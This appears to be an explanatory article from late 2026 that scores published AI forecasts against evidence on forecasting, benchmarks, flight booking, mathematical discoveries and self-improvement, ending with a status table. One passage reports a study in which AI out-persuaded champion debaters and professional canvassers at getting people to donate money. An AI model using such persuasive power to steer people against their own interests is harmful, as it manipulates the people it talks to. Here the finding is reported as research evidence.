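By the first half of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that language models were better than the median member of the public and about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. If the trend continued in a straight line, the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. But the institute's test includes many questions about whether some statistic will rise, so it doesn't measure geopolitical forecasting alone. Matching individual superforecasters also wouldn't refute the prediction, because AI would have to clearly beat a trained team to do that.

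The prediction about persuasion has fared worse so far. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The debaters and canvassers were trained, as the prediction requires, and a donation is an action, not just a stated opinion.

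However, a donation isn't necessarily against the donor's interest. Someone who gives to a good cause may be glad to have done so, unlike someone who hands her savings to a fraudster, so the result doesn't contradict the prediction as written. But the prediction rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are already near the limit in such tasks. If that is right, a machine should not be able to raise almost three times as much as professionals do.

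### Benchmarks, flights and new mathematics

The joint statement in Asterisk said that by 2027 or 2028 AI could beat the best people on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and that it could even do so on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve completely. The best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions set by ARC Prize, which runs the test, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the model's memory.

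Some benchmarks may never give a clear result. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct answers. The statement is also only that saturation is possible, so a few benchmarks that remain unsaturated until 2029 would not refute it.

Progress on unfamiliar games also bears on Lunt's prediction that, by the end of 2027, AI will beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, after about 112,000 steps. Pokémon is a weaker test than ARC-AGI-3 because the internet is full of guides to it.

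The prediction about flights is hedged even more heavily, since both teams said only that they wouldn't be very surprised by failure in 2029. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its announcement showed the agent booking a trip on Expedia. One successful booking doesn't show that the agent is reliable, and nobody can settle the question before the end of 2029.

The statement's most vulnerable prediction is that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. In September it made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. They include a result on where the Riemann zeta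 function has no zeros and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Such proofs are much stronger evidence than a company's claims, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Specialists will need time to check hundreds of papers and decide which ones matter.

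Even if most of these results are correct, whether they refute the prediction depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. The best-known results answer questions people had already asked. A model that proves such results can clearly find new knowledge, but choosing a worthwhile question is also part of research. Results about the physical world are less clear. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

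The mathematical results also count against Lunt's prediction that through 2027 AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. Hundreds of proofs from one model are hard to call accidental, though the prediction could still hold if few of them turn out to be important.

### The scores in late 2026

The table covers the main dated claims, along with Narayanan and Kapoor's two undated ones. It omits Buterin's response because its claims are conditional on superintelligence. "Cannot be judged" means the deadline has not passed and current evidence gives little indication of the result.

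| Claim | Date | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Wrong | The best score was 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Apparently wrong | The team has seen no sign of it |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company earns $55 billion a year | End of 2026 | Met | Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October |
| *AI 2027*: AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Probably met at one company | METR's assessment implies it, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence |
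| *AI 2027*: superhuman coder, then superintelligence | March and December 2027 | Cannot be judged | Progress has been slower than in the story, but may be speeding up |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will not clearly beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting | None | Standing | AI is still behind the best people, and the gap is closing |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: the same for persuasion against people's own interest | None | Weakened | AI beat experts at raising donations, but no study has tested the exact claim |
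| Joint statement: most benchmarks could be saturated | 2027 or 2028 | On track | Scores rose steeply in 2026, even on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Joint statement: AI may still fail to book flights reliably | End of 2029 | Cannot be judged | Demonstrations don't measure reliability |
| Joint statement: AI cannot discover new science independently | Early 2029 | In serious doubt | AI has produced new proofs, many still unchecked, mostly on questions people had posed |
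| Lunt: people broadly agree that language models have reached a plateau | End of 2027 | Looks wrong | Capability scores were still rising quickly in September 2026 |
| Lunt: AI is not meaningfully improving itself | End of 2027 | In doubt | AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but people still direct it |
| Lunt: no useful humanoid robots beyond demonstrations | End of 2027 | Standing | Most buyers still want them for research or marketing |
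| Citrini: unemployment above 10% | June 2028 | Cannot be judged | There was no widespread displacement by August 2026 |
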